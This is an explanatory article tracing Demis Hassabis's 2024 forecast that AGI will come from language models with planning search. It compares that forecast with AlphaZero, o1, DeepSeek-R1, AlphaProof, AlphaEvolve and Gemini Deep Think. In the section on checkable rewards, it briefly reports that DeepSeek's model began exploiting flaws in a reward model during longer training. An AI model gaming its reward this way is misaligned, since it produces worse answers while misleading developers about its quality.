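# Demis Hassabis's February 2024 forecast: AGI-like systems within a decade, built by adding search to language models

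## February 2024: what Hassabis said about AGI and how to build it

Demis Hassabis uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, though other people apply the term to less capable systems. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with AGI as its goal, and in early 2024 he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Google had formed by merging DeepMind with its Google Brain team. He made two forecasts about AGI in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Demis Hassabis*, released on 28 February 2024.

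Hassabis said he "wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade." He bet that large models able to handle text, images and other media would be part of the final system, but that "they probably won't be enough on their own" and AGI would also need "additional planning search on top".

Hassabis's forecast of when AGI will arrive could be right even if his forecast of how it will be built is wrong, and vice versa. A large model without a search program might reach AGI by 2034, or search might prove essential but AGI still take thirty years. Hassabis declined to give a specific date, even after Patel told him that his co-founder Shane Legg favoured 2028, and said only that the twenty-year project they had begun in 2010 was on track. He said much more about the design, and most of that is specific enough to check.

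### Language models and AlphaZero

The large language models of early 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, were neural networks trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, such a model picks a likely next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats. This loop doesn't compare possible answers or go back to an early step that went wrong. Users could ask a model to write out its intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", which often improved the answer, but the model still followed a single path. Hassabis thought these systems were useful for summaries and simple writing but not yet reliable enough for science. He said they lacked planning, search and a memory of earlier conversations, among other things.

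AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, considers many sequences of moves before it chooses a move. It starts with a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The first is a probability for each possible move, which serves as an initial estimate of which moves are worth playing. The second is a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which estimates how the game will end.

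Monte Carlo tree search then refines the initial estimate by building a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the running average for every move along the path.

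At each step down the tree the program needs a rule for choosing which move to follow. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, give the rule in full. Slightly simplified, it is:

score = Q + c × P × √N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move so far. P is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated the current position. N(parent) is the number of times the search has visited the current position, and N(move) is the number of times it has tried the move from there. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. The program follows the move with the highest score.

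Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has visited a position 16 times: once to open it, 12 times to try move A and 3 times to try move B. The network initially gave A a probability (P) of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, but the positions that follow A have averaged only 0.40, while those that follow B have averaged 0.55.

- Move A: 0.40 + 0.7 × 4 / 13, or about 0.62
- Move B: 0.55 + 0.3 × 4 / 4, or 0.85

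The next simulation therefore explores B. If it reaches a bad position, with a value of −0.25, B's average drops to 0.35 and its score to about 0.60. A's score is still about 0.62, so the search returns to A. The program thus spends most of its simulations on moves that keep looking good and occasionally tries the others. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

Self-play supplies the training data. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and searches before every move, and the rules decide the result. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity (leaving out a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large):

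loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value that the network predicted. π is the share of visits that the search gave each move, and p is the probability that the network gave it. So the network learns to predict results and to guess at once what the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The next search starts from that better guess. For chess, Silver and colleagues trained the network on 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move, in about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero later played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

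AlphaZero can do all this because it has the exact rules of the game, which determine what position each move leads to and who has won. A program that plans in the real world has no such rules for predicting the results of its actions or judging whether it succeeded. Much of what Hassabis told Patel was about how to replace them.

### A large model with search on top

Hassabis wanted large models to become "more and more reliable world models", meaning internal representations of how things behave that can be used to predict what an action would lead to. In his design, a planning program would use those predictions to work towards a goal, much as a chess program uses the rules to work out what a move would lead to.

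Patel asked whether AGI might instead come from pure reinforcement learning, meaning trial and reward with no human text. Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why it could not, and said that some people at Google DeepMind were working on that. But he thought it made no sense to throw away the knowledge people had already put on the web. He said that starting from a large model was "by far the quickest way to get to AGI", and the most plausible. This part of his forecast would be wrong only if a system that learned everything from scratch reached AGI first.

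The claim that large models need planning search is harder to interpret, because it depends on what counts as search. Patel had asked about tree search, and Hassabis replied that his teams were working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms on top" of the models. That suggests explicit search, in which a separate program calls the model many times, compares the alternatives and chooses among them. But in the same answer he also spoke of "chaining thought, lines of reasoning, together", which is looser. The reasoning models that appeared later in 2024, which try out and abandon ideas within one long answer, would fit this looser description but not explicit search. Explicit search seems the more natural reading, because Hassabis put the search "on top" of the model both times he described the design and used AlphaZero as his example throughout.

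In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still expected AGI to depend on combining Gemini's world models with AlphaGo's search and planning techniques. By then he had added specialised tools, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold.

Hassabis said only that scaling would "probably" not be enough, because he did not claim to know how far larger models would go. Patel asked him about the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, that enough computing power and a wide enough range of data will produce intelligence without further ideas. Hassabis called this "kind of an empirical question". He said nobody knew whether scaling would hit "an asymptote or a brick wall", and that the way to find out was to push it as hard as possible. Meanwhile, about half of his laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into inventing new architectures and algorithms, though this was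 a loose description of priorities and he gave no budget. His "loose betting" was that AGI would need both scaling and new inventions.

He also had reason to doubt his instinct here, because he had underrated scaling before and could be doing so again. He told Patel that five or more years earlier, he would have said that forming concepts and abstractions might take another algorithmic breakthrough. Large models later seemed to pick them up implicitly, without one.

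### Early evidence from small models

Other researchers had already started combining tree search with language models. In 2023, two methods, Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning, had a model suggest several possible next steps and then prompted a model to grade them. Neither searched more than ten steps deep. In September 2023, Feng and colleagues came closer to AlphaZero's method. For the reasoning tasks, they used LLaMA2-7B, a fairly small open model, and treated each sentence of reasoning as a move. They trained a second copy of the model as a value model, which estimates how good a partial answer is, instead of prompting a model for grades.

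Training the value model made a large difference. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With the same type of search, the system solved 64.8% of the puzzles when the trained value model graded the steps, and 21.0% when the much stronger GPT-3.5 did. The best search method solved 71.3%, while the same language model without search solved 12.7%.

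That last comparison favours search, which generated nearly nine times as much text per puzzle. For a fairer comparison, Feng and colleagues let the plain model write many complete answers, until it had used a similar amount of text, and then picked one by a vote weighted by a trained scoring model. This method solved 50.6% of the Game of 24 puzzles, still well behind the best search. On chess endgames it won 73.8% of the time, against 98.8% for the best search. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 52.3% and the best search 52.5%, which is no real difference.

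So search seems to have been worth the extra computation when an early mistake would ruin everything after it, or when the task needed a long plan. On short word problems, writing several answers and voting worked just as well as search. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not yet scale to very large problems, because every added branch takes more computation. The results were encouraging for Hassabis's approach, but they came from small models and narrow tasks.

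### How much search a good model needs

Patel said that even AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had taken a lot of computing power to run, and that using a large language model at every branch of a search tree would take far more. Hassabis mentioned cheaper computing and more efficient methods, but his main answer was that "the better your world model is, the more efficient your search can be."

He supported it with round figures from chess. Traditional programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, might look at millions of possible moves for each decision. AlphaZero looks at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred moves. Published speeds imply much higher counts for both programs. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of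 the 1997 match, and uses a three-minute search as its reference. AlphaZero and Stockfish had one minute per move in their 2017 match.

| Program | Hassabis's figure per decision | Published speed | Positions per move at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | millions | 126 million a second | about 23 billion in three minutes |
| Stockfish, 2017 | millions | 70 million a second | about 4.2 billion in one minute |
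| AlphaZero, 2017 | tens of thousands | 80,000 a second | about 4.8 million in one minute |

The round figures probably come from *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. A graphic in the post gives hundreds of moves per decision for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for the best chess engines. The post also lists the programs' speeds as 60,000 and 60 million positions per second, so the graphic seems to show about one second of search. The grandmaster figure has better support. Psychologists studying how chess masters think found that masters seldom considered more than about a hundred continuations, though later work with very complex positions found counts up to ten times higher.

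The correction does not weaken the argument much, because the argument depends on the ratio of positions searched. AlphaZero searched roughly a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish and still won. Silver and colleagues found that it won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

Searching fewer positions does not reduce computation proportionally, because AlphaZero runs a deep neural network on each position, while Stockfish used a formula that needed much less computation. This matters a great deal for language models, where each evaluation takes even more computation.

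A better model may not lead to less search overall. In some studies of complex positions, stronger human players searched more than weaker ones. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Hassabis allowed for this when he said that with a better model "you can get further with your search". His principle is best read as saying that a system with a better model should need fewer attempts to reach the same result, not that developers will use less search.

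He extended the idea to people. Human brains, he said, are "not built for doing Monte Carlo tree search". He said Einstein made up for this with extremely accurate mental models of physics, which brought him to a promising place where he needed only a little exploration.

### Goals, data and questions

AlphaZero's training also depends on knowing who won. Patel asked whether anyone would be able to tell which of a language model's written-out thoughts deserve a reward. Hassabis agreed that this was a real challenge. He said that games come with a score, but that for real-world problems it can be much harder to define a goal that is general and still points the system in the right direction. He added that in science there are usually ways to specify the goal.

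In *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a nearly minute-by-minute commentary published three days after the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote "Suspicious dodge?" next to this answer. The suspicion was fair because Patel had asked about judging thoughts in general, and Hassabis narrowed his answer to the area where judging is easiest. Still, the answer implies something testable. If the reward is the hard part, AlphaZero's methods should work first where a computer can check the result, as in mathematical proofs or software, and more slowly where success is a matter of opinion. Patel later asked about such an imbalance, and Hassabis said his teams were making great progress in mathematics, theorem proving and coding.

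Hassabis was "very optimistic" that models could get past a shortage of training data. He pointed to video and other material that developers had not fully used, to realistic simulations, and to self-play, in which systems would converse or compete with each other. Patel objected that a model's own output might only repeat what was already in its training data. Hassabis replied tentatively that finding the gaps in a dataset and generating material to fill them would take "a whole science", which was still at an early stage.

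This weakness is related to the problem of rewards. AlphaZero learns something new from its games because the winner is determined by the rules, which are independent of the network. When two language models talk to each other, no comparable rules determine whether the exchange was good, unless someone supplies a check.

Feng and colleagues had such a check because they knew the right answers to their maths problems. One round of training on correct solutions found by their search raised the model's GSM8K score without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. Sampling many answers without search and training on the correct ones gave almost the same result, up to 47.5%. Synthetic data helped, but most of the gain seems to have come from checking the answers and little from the tree search.

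Hassabis's last technical claim was that the systems of the time could not form a hypothesis or "ask the right question", which he called the hardest part of science. They could search an enormous space of possible solutions, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shape of a protein, but they needed to be given a clear objective. Search alone does not obviously fix this, because a tree search needs a starting point, a set of possible moves and a way to score the results, and a scientist who has worked out all three has already asked the question.

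## 2024 and 2025: reasoning models learned to plan without tree search

On 12 September 2024, about six months after the interview, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had trained the chain of thought itself with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the first one failed. Researchers soon called such systems reasoning models.

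OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against the amount of reinforcement learning and against test-time compute, the computation the model uses while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both plots, but the scales were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. AlphaZero had used tree search to turn thinking time into better moves, and o1 got a similar benefit by writing more.

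The main test was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems with one answer each. o1's score depended on how many answers OpenAI collected:

- 74% with a single answer
- 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers
- 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 answers

The 93% result used a simple form of explicit search. A program outside the model collected 1,000 complete attempts, scored them and kept the best. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a 2024 roadmap for reproducing o1, lists this method ("best-of-N") as a search strategy alongside Monte Carlo tree search. It is much cruder than AlphaZero's search, because every attempt starts from the beginning and the program cannot branch off from a promising step. Choosing from 1,000 answers added 19 percentage points to the score, compared with the 62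 gained by moving from GPT-4o to a single o1 answer.

Selection mattered more in programming. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. Using test cases and a learned scorer to choose the 50 earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. It could often write a good program, but that program was difficult to identify among the others.

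### DeepSeek-R1's training recipe

OpenAI did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one for a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and *Nature* carried a later version of the paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experiment they named R1-Zero. They took a large model that had learned only to predict text and applied reinforcement learning directly, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Each round of training had four steps:

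1. The model writes 16 answers to each question.
2. A program checks them, by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running code against tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (A separate reward covers the format.)
3. The program works out how far each answer stands above or below the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

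Suppose 2 of the group's 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. If only 1 answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so the method gives rare successes more weight. If all 8 were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

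Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero had no search to learn from. It received one reward for each complete answer, and the group average replaced a value model. Guo and colleagues left out the value model because it would be about as large as the language model and would have a very hard task. It would have to predict from a partial answer whether the complete answer will be right, even though the language model may later revise what it has written.

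R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, it began to check its work and explore alternatives, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The reinforcement learning included no examples of this behaviour, but the model may have learned some of it from earlier training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

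R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds on general tasks. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. Leading models have since largely solved tests of this kind, so AIME no longer distinguishes between them.

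### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek had also tried the approach Hassabis described. Its researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, so that a tree search could branch between them. They guided the search with a value model trained beforehand. They then trained the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle, as AlphaZero does.

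The tree search did not work at scale, for two reasons. First, a chess position allows a limited number of moves, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows enormously with every token. The researchers capped how far the search could expand each point in the tree to keep it manageable, but this could leave the search stuck with mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guided every step, so its errors damaged the whole search. The researchers found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to improve from round to round, which AlphaGo had depended on.

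This is probably the best single piece of evidence on Hassabis's technical forecast, because one team tried both methods and the simpler one matched o1. Feng and colleagues had found something similar with a much smaller model. Training it on correct answers helped, but using tree search to find those answers added little.

Still, this was one team's attempt, and DeepSeek published no scores showing how far it fell short. The researchers cautioned that their failure did not mean the method could not produce good reasoning models. They also thought tree search could improve a finished model's answers if paired with a good value model, but they could not get search to keep improving the model itself.

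The stricter reading of the forecast is that models need explicit search. R1's success counts against this, at least for competition maths and programming, but does not settle what AGI would need.

### The dispute over o3

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, and people immediately began to argue about how it worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles the researcher François Chollet designed to test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5%. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

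Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search", presumably with another model evaluating them. He acknowledged that this was speculation, and added that Hassabis had hinted at the idea in 2023.

The same day, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "'just' an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up the reinforcement learning further, in posts that appear in *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reported that he was describing the whole o-series as LLMs trained with RL. An OpenAI representative had earlier told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", according to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1*.

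Some outside researchers had come to the same view. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, first thought o1 used a shallow search with a checker for each step, but in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) he argued that one long chain of thought would be enough. He suggested that OpenAI could have produced even its plot of accuracy against test-time compute without search, by asking the same questions many times, sorting the answers by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. Denny Zhou, who worked on reasoning at Hassabis's own company, went further, calling the combination of search and current reinforcement learning a "dead end", according to *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

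ARC Prize reported that o3 used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 5.7 billion with 1,024. Both work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more attempts of the same length. This is what one would expect from a model writing separate chains of thought, though it doesn't rule out some branching within each attempt. Something must also have turned the 1,024 attempts into a final answer, so the 87.5% score probably involved at least a vote or a simple selection on top of the model.

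McAleese was in a position to know, and R1 showed a month later that a model could match o1 without tree search. R1-Zero also cast doubt on Chollet's view that such systems relied on chains of thought labelled by human experts. But OpenAI has not disclosed o3's training data, its exact reward signals, whether it used search to produce training examples, or how the preview combined its samples. It also hides the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview and used less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 53% at its medium setting, and called explanations of its performance speculative.

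### Gains where a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning did help first with problems that have checkable answers, as Hassabis's remarks about rewards had implied. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on about 80,000 questions in maths, programming, science and logic, all of which a program could mark. It left out mathematical proofs, one of the areas Hassabis had mentioned, because their correctness was too difficult to determine. (A proof in a formal language avoids this problem, which is how DeepMind's AlphaProof could learn from proofs.)

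For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek had to use reward models, networks trained to predict which answer people would prefer. It used them for only the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage. With more steps, the language model started to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

The scores of R1's intermediate versions show the imbalance. One stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of open-ended answers, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Similarly, when OpenAI asked people to compare o1-preview with GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

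This limit remained after the first reasoning models appeared. By March 2026, training on automatically checked answers had become the dominant way to produce such models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But *SARL* (2026), which proposes a way to train without known answers, describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in areas where the truth is ambiguous.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

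AlphaZero discovered strategies that nobody had shown it. One of the main disputes of 2025 was whether reasoning models do anything comparable. If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, discoveries would have to come from something else, perhaps search.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it might solve A 60% of the time and B never. Its average success rate would rise from 3.5% to 30%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve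 both, and the trained model only A.

That is roughly what they found in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

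A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a number correctly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore also required the reasoning to be right, as judged by another language model. By this stricter count, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model all the way to 1,024 attempts. They also proved that rewarding only the final answer favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

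Lucky guesses cannot explain all of the base models' correct answers, though. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. They also saw base models overtake the reasoning models in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Part of the disagreement came from testing on problems of different difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, the range covered in the original training, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the result after 128 attempts. When they trained on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations,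 the score at 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. Problems far beyond the model's ability did not produce such gains, which makes sense because the model has nothing to learn from a group of answers that are all wrong.

It also depends on whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that mastered two maths skills separately through reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem needed both, and scored near zero when one needed a new strategy. Training on combinations gave better results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learning a number puzzle went on to solve versions whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%.

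Two papers from June 2026 suggest that the original worry was largely right for plain reinforcement learning on small models. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. Reinforcement learning on longer problems produced no new method, but models that had seen both methods reached at least 95% because they learned which one suited each problem. Models that had seen only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

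Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score at 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. When a teacher model first supplied solutions to a few problems near the limit of the model's ability, the score rose to 9.8 points above the base model's. Training could raise that limit, but the new ideas came from the teacher.

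All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they do not show what reinforcement learning can achieve at the largest scale. They do support Hassabis's view that it makes sense to start from a model that has already absorbed human knowledge. They also leave open the possibility that search could find the first correct answer to a problem that ordinary sampling never solves, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that such a search would be hard to build.

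### Self-play with a program as referee

Hassabis had hoped self-play could help overcome a shortage of training data. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a version for language models and compared it to AlphaZero. One model sets problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, its input and its output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter runs the code to reject broken problems and check the answers.

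The model also gets a reward for setting problems that are hard but solvable. The reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A problem that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts thus earns 0.75, and one that it gets right in 7 of 8 earns 0.125.

Two 7-billion-parameter models practised only on code, with no human-written questions in this stage, yet their average maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. They outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. So self-play can work for language models when an independent check, here the interpreter, replaces the rules of a game. "Zero data" is a slight exaggeration, since the models had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

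Absolute Zero also bears on Hassabis's complaint that AI systems could not "ask the right question". Its model learns to generate questions that it can benefit from answering, but the reward measures only how difficult a question is for the solver, not whether the answer would matter to anyone.

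## 2024 to 2026: systems that put explicit search on top of language models

While OpenAI and DeepSeek trained models to reason within one long answer, Google DeepMind kept working on the design Hassabis had described to Patel. It announced its first strong result, from a system called AlphaProof, on 25 July 2024, seven weeks before OpenAI released o1.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Writing a proof in Lean is rather like playing a game. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. That statement is the starting position. One possible first move is to write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Lean checks that the move is legal and returns what is left to prove, that 2a + 2b is even. A second move rewrites the sum as 2(a + b),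 and Lean shows that nothing is left to prove. Like the rules of chess, Lean determines the position after each move and whether the game has been won.

The language model suggests steps and the search explores them. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof generates candidate answers and searches over proof steps to prove or disprove them. Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data for the language model, which improves its suggestions on harder problems.

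People had written too few Lean proofs to train such a system by imitation. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean. AlphaProof needed only the statements, because it could search for the proofs itself and Lean would check them. Even a bad translation could be useful, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

DeepMind tested the system on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a high school contest with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 points met the silver medal standard, one point short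 of gold.

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It made up variations of a problem, proved some of them and learned from those proofs until it could solve the original. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from tree search and how much from the extra training.

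AlphaProof probably avoided some of the trouble DeepSeek had when it tried tree search on ordinary text, because steps in Lean are short and Lean immediately rejects invalid ones. But the method only works on problems that someone can state formally. *Nature* published the method in November 2025, and Nature Asia (2025) reported that the researchers acknowledged limitations on difficult problems outside competition-style mathematics.

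### Search outside the model and inside it

AlphaProof used Lean to compute the result of each step. Hassabis wanted the large model itself to make such predictions, and a DeepMind team tried this with board games in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek et al., 2024). The team trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other games. It learned to write out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. Strong game programs such as Stockfish supplied the estimates used in training. On random chess positions unlike anything in normal play, the model still wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

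The researchers then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model to evaluate each new position, without a game engine to supply the rules. In internal search, the model wrote out a small search tree as text, with moves, replies and scores, and then chose a move, all in one call.

External search made the chess player clearly stronger:

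| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating (Elo) | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 12 minutes |

The first and last rows differ by 286 rating points, so the stronger player should take about 84% of the points in a match. The ratings with search are rough because the scale comes from fast games that these versions were too slow to play. The times show why Patel had asked about cost. Each doubling of simulations added about 50 points, and the last doubling took nearly six extra minutes per move.

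Internal search also helped, and the model played better when it wrote out larger trees. In one example it first preferred a quiet move, then looked one step further and found the only winning move, a capture. The trees were small, at most four moves wide and two deep in the tests, and the model had learned to write them from examples built with Stockfish. Still, the experiment showed that a language model can carry out a recognisable tree search without a separate program running it.

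This is the clearest demonstration of Hassabis's idea that a language model can serve as the world model for a planner. But the model handled only board games, which it learned from programs that already played extremely well. Schultz and colleagues called it an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation. Patel had raised much the same problem when he asked how anyone would know which thoughts to reward.

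### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

Explicit search does not have to build a tree. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs by a process modelled on evolution. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program, along with an evaluator that scores any program automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop that follows:

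1. The system picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. A language model changes them to produce new candidates.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the candidates.
4. The system stores them and starts again.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system used the fast Gemini Flash model to try many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for better suggestions. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for this case, from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, takes 49. The changes that led to the new matrix algorithms took 15 rounds of mutation, not a single answer from the model, so the search seems to have contributed to the result.

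A program from AlphaEvolve that schedules jobs in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another of AlphaEvolve's improvements cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By May 2026 Google was using the system regularly to design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

All of this depends on a good score, which can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. Hassabis had told Patel that in science there are usually ways to specify the goal. That seems right for these problems, but specifying it took more work than his answer suggested.

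### Deep Think and the 2025 Olympiad

DeepMind returned to the Olympiad in 2025 with a general model. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that gives Gemini more time to reason, solved five of the six problems for 35 points, a gold medal score. It read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean. It finished within the contestants' time limit, and IMO graders checked the proofs.

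Luong and Lockhart (2025) briefly describe the method in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Deep Think uses "parallel thinking", which means it explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. DeepMind also trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of good solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

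Their account doesn't mention a tree, a value model or a separate program that chooses between the lines of thought. It also doesn't give the number of lines or explain how the model combines them. In March 2026 Hassabis wrote that Deep Think had won gold "using an approach inspired by AlphaGo". He may have meant a real tree search, or only the general idea of considering several options before choosing one.

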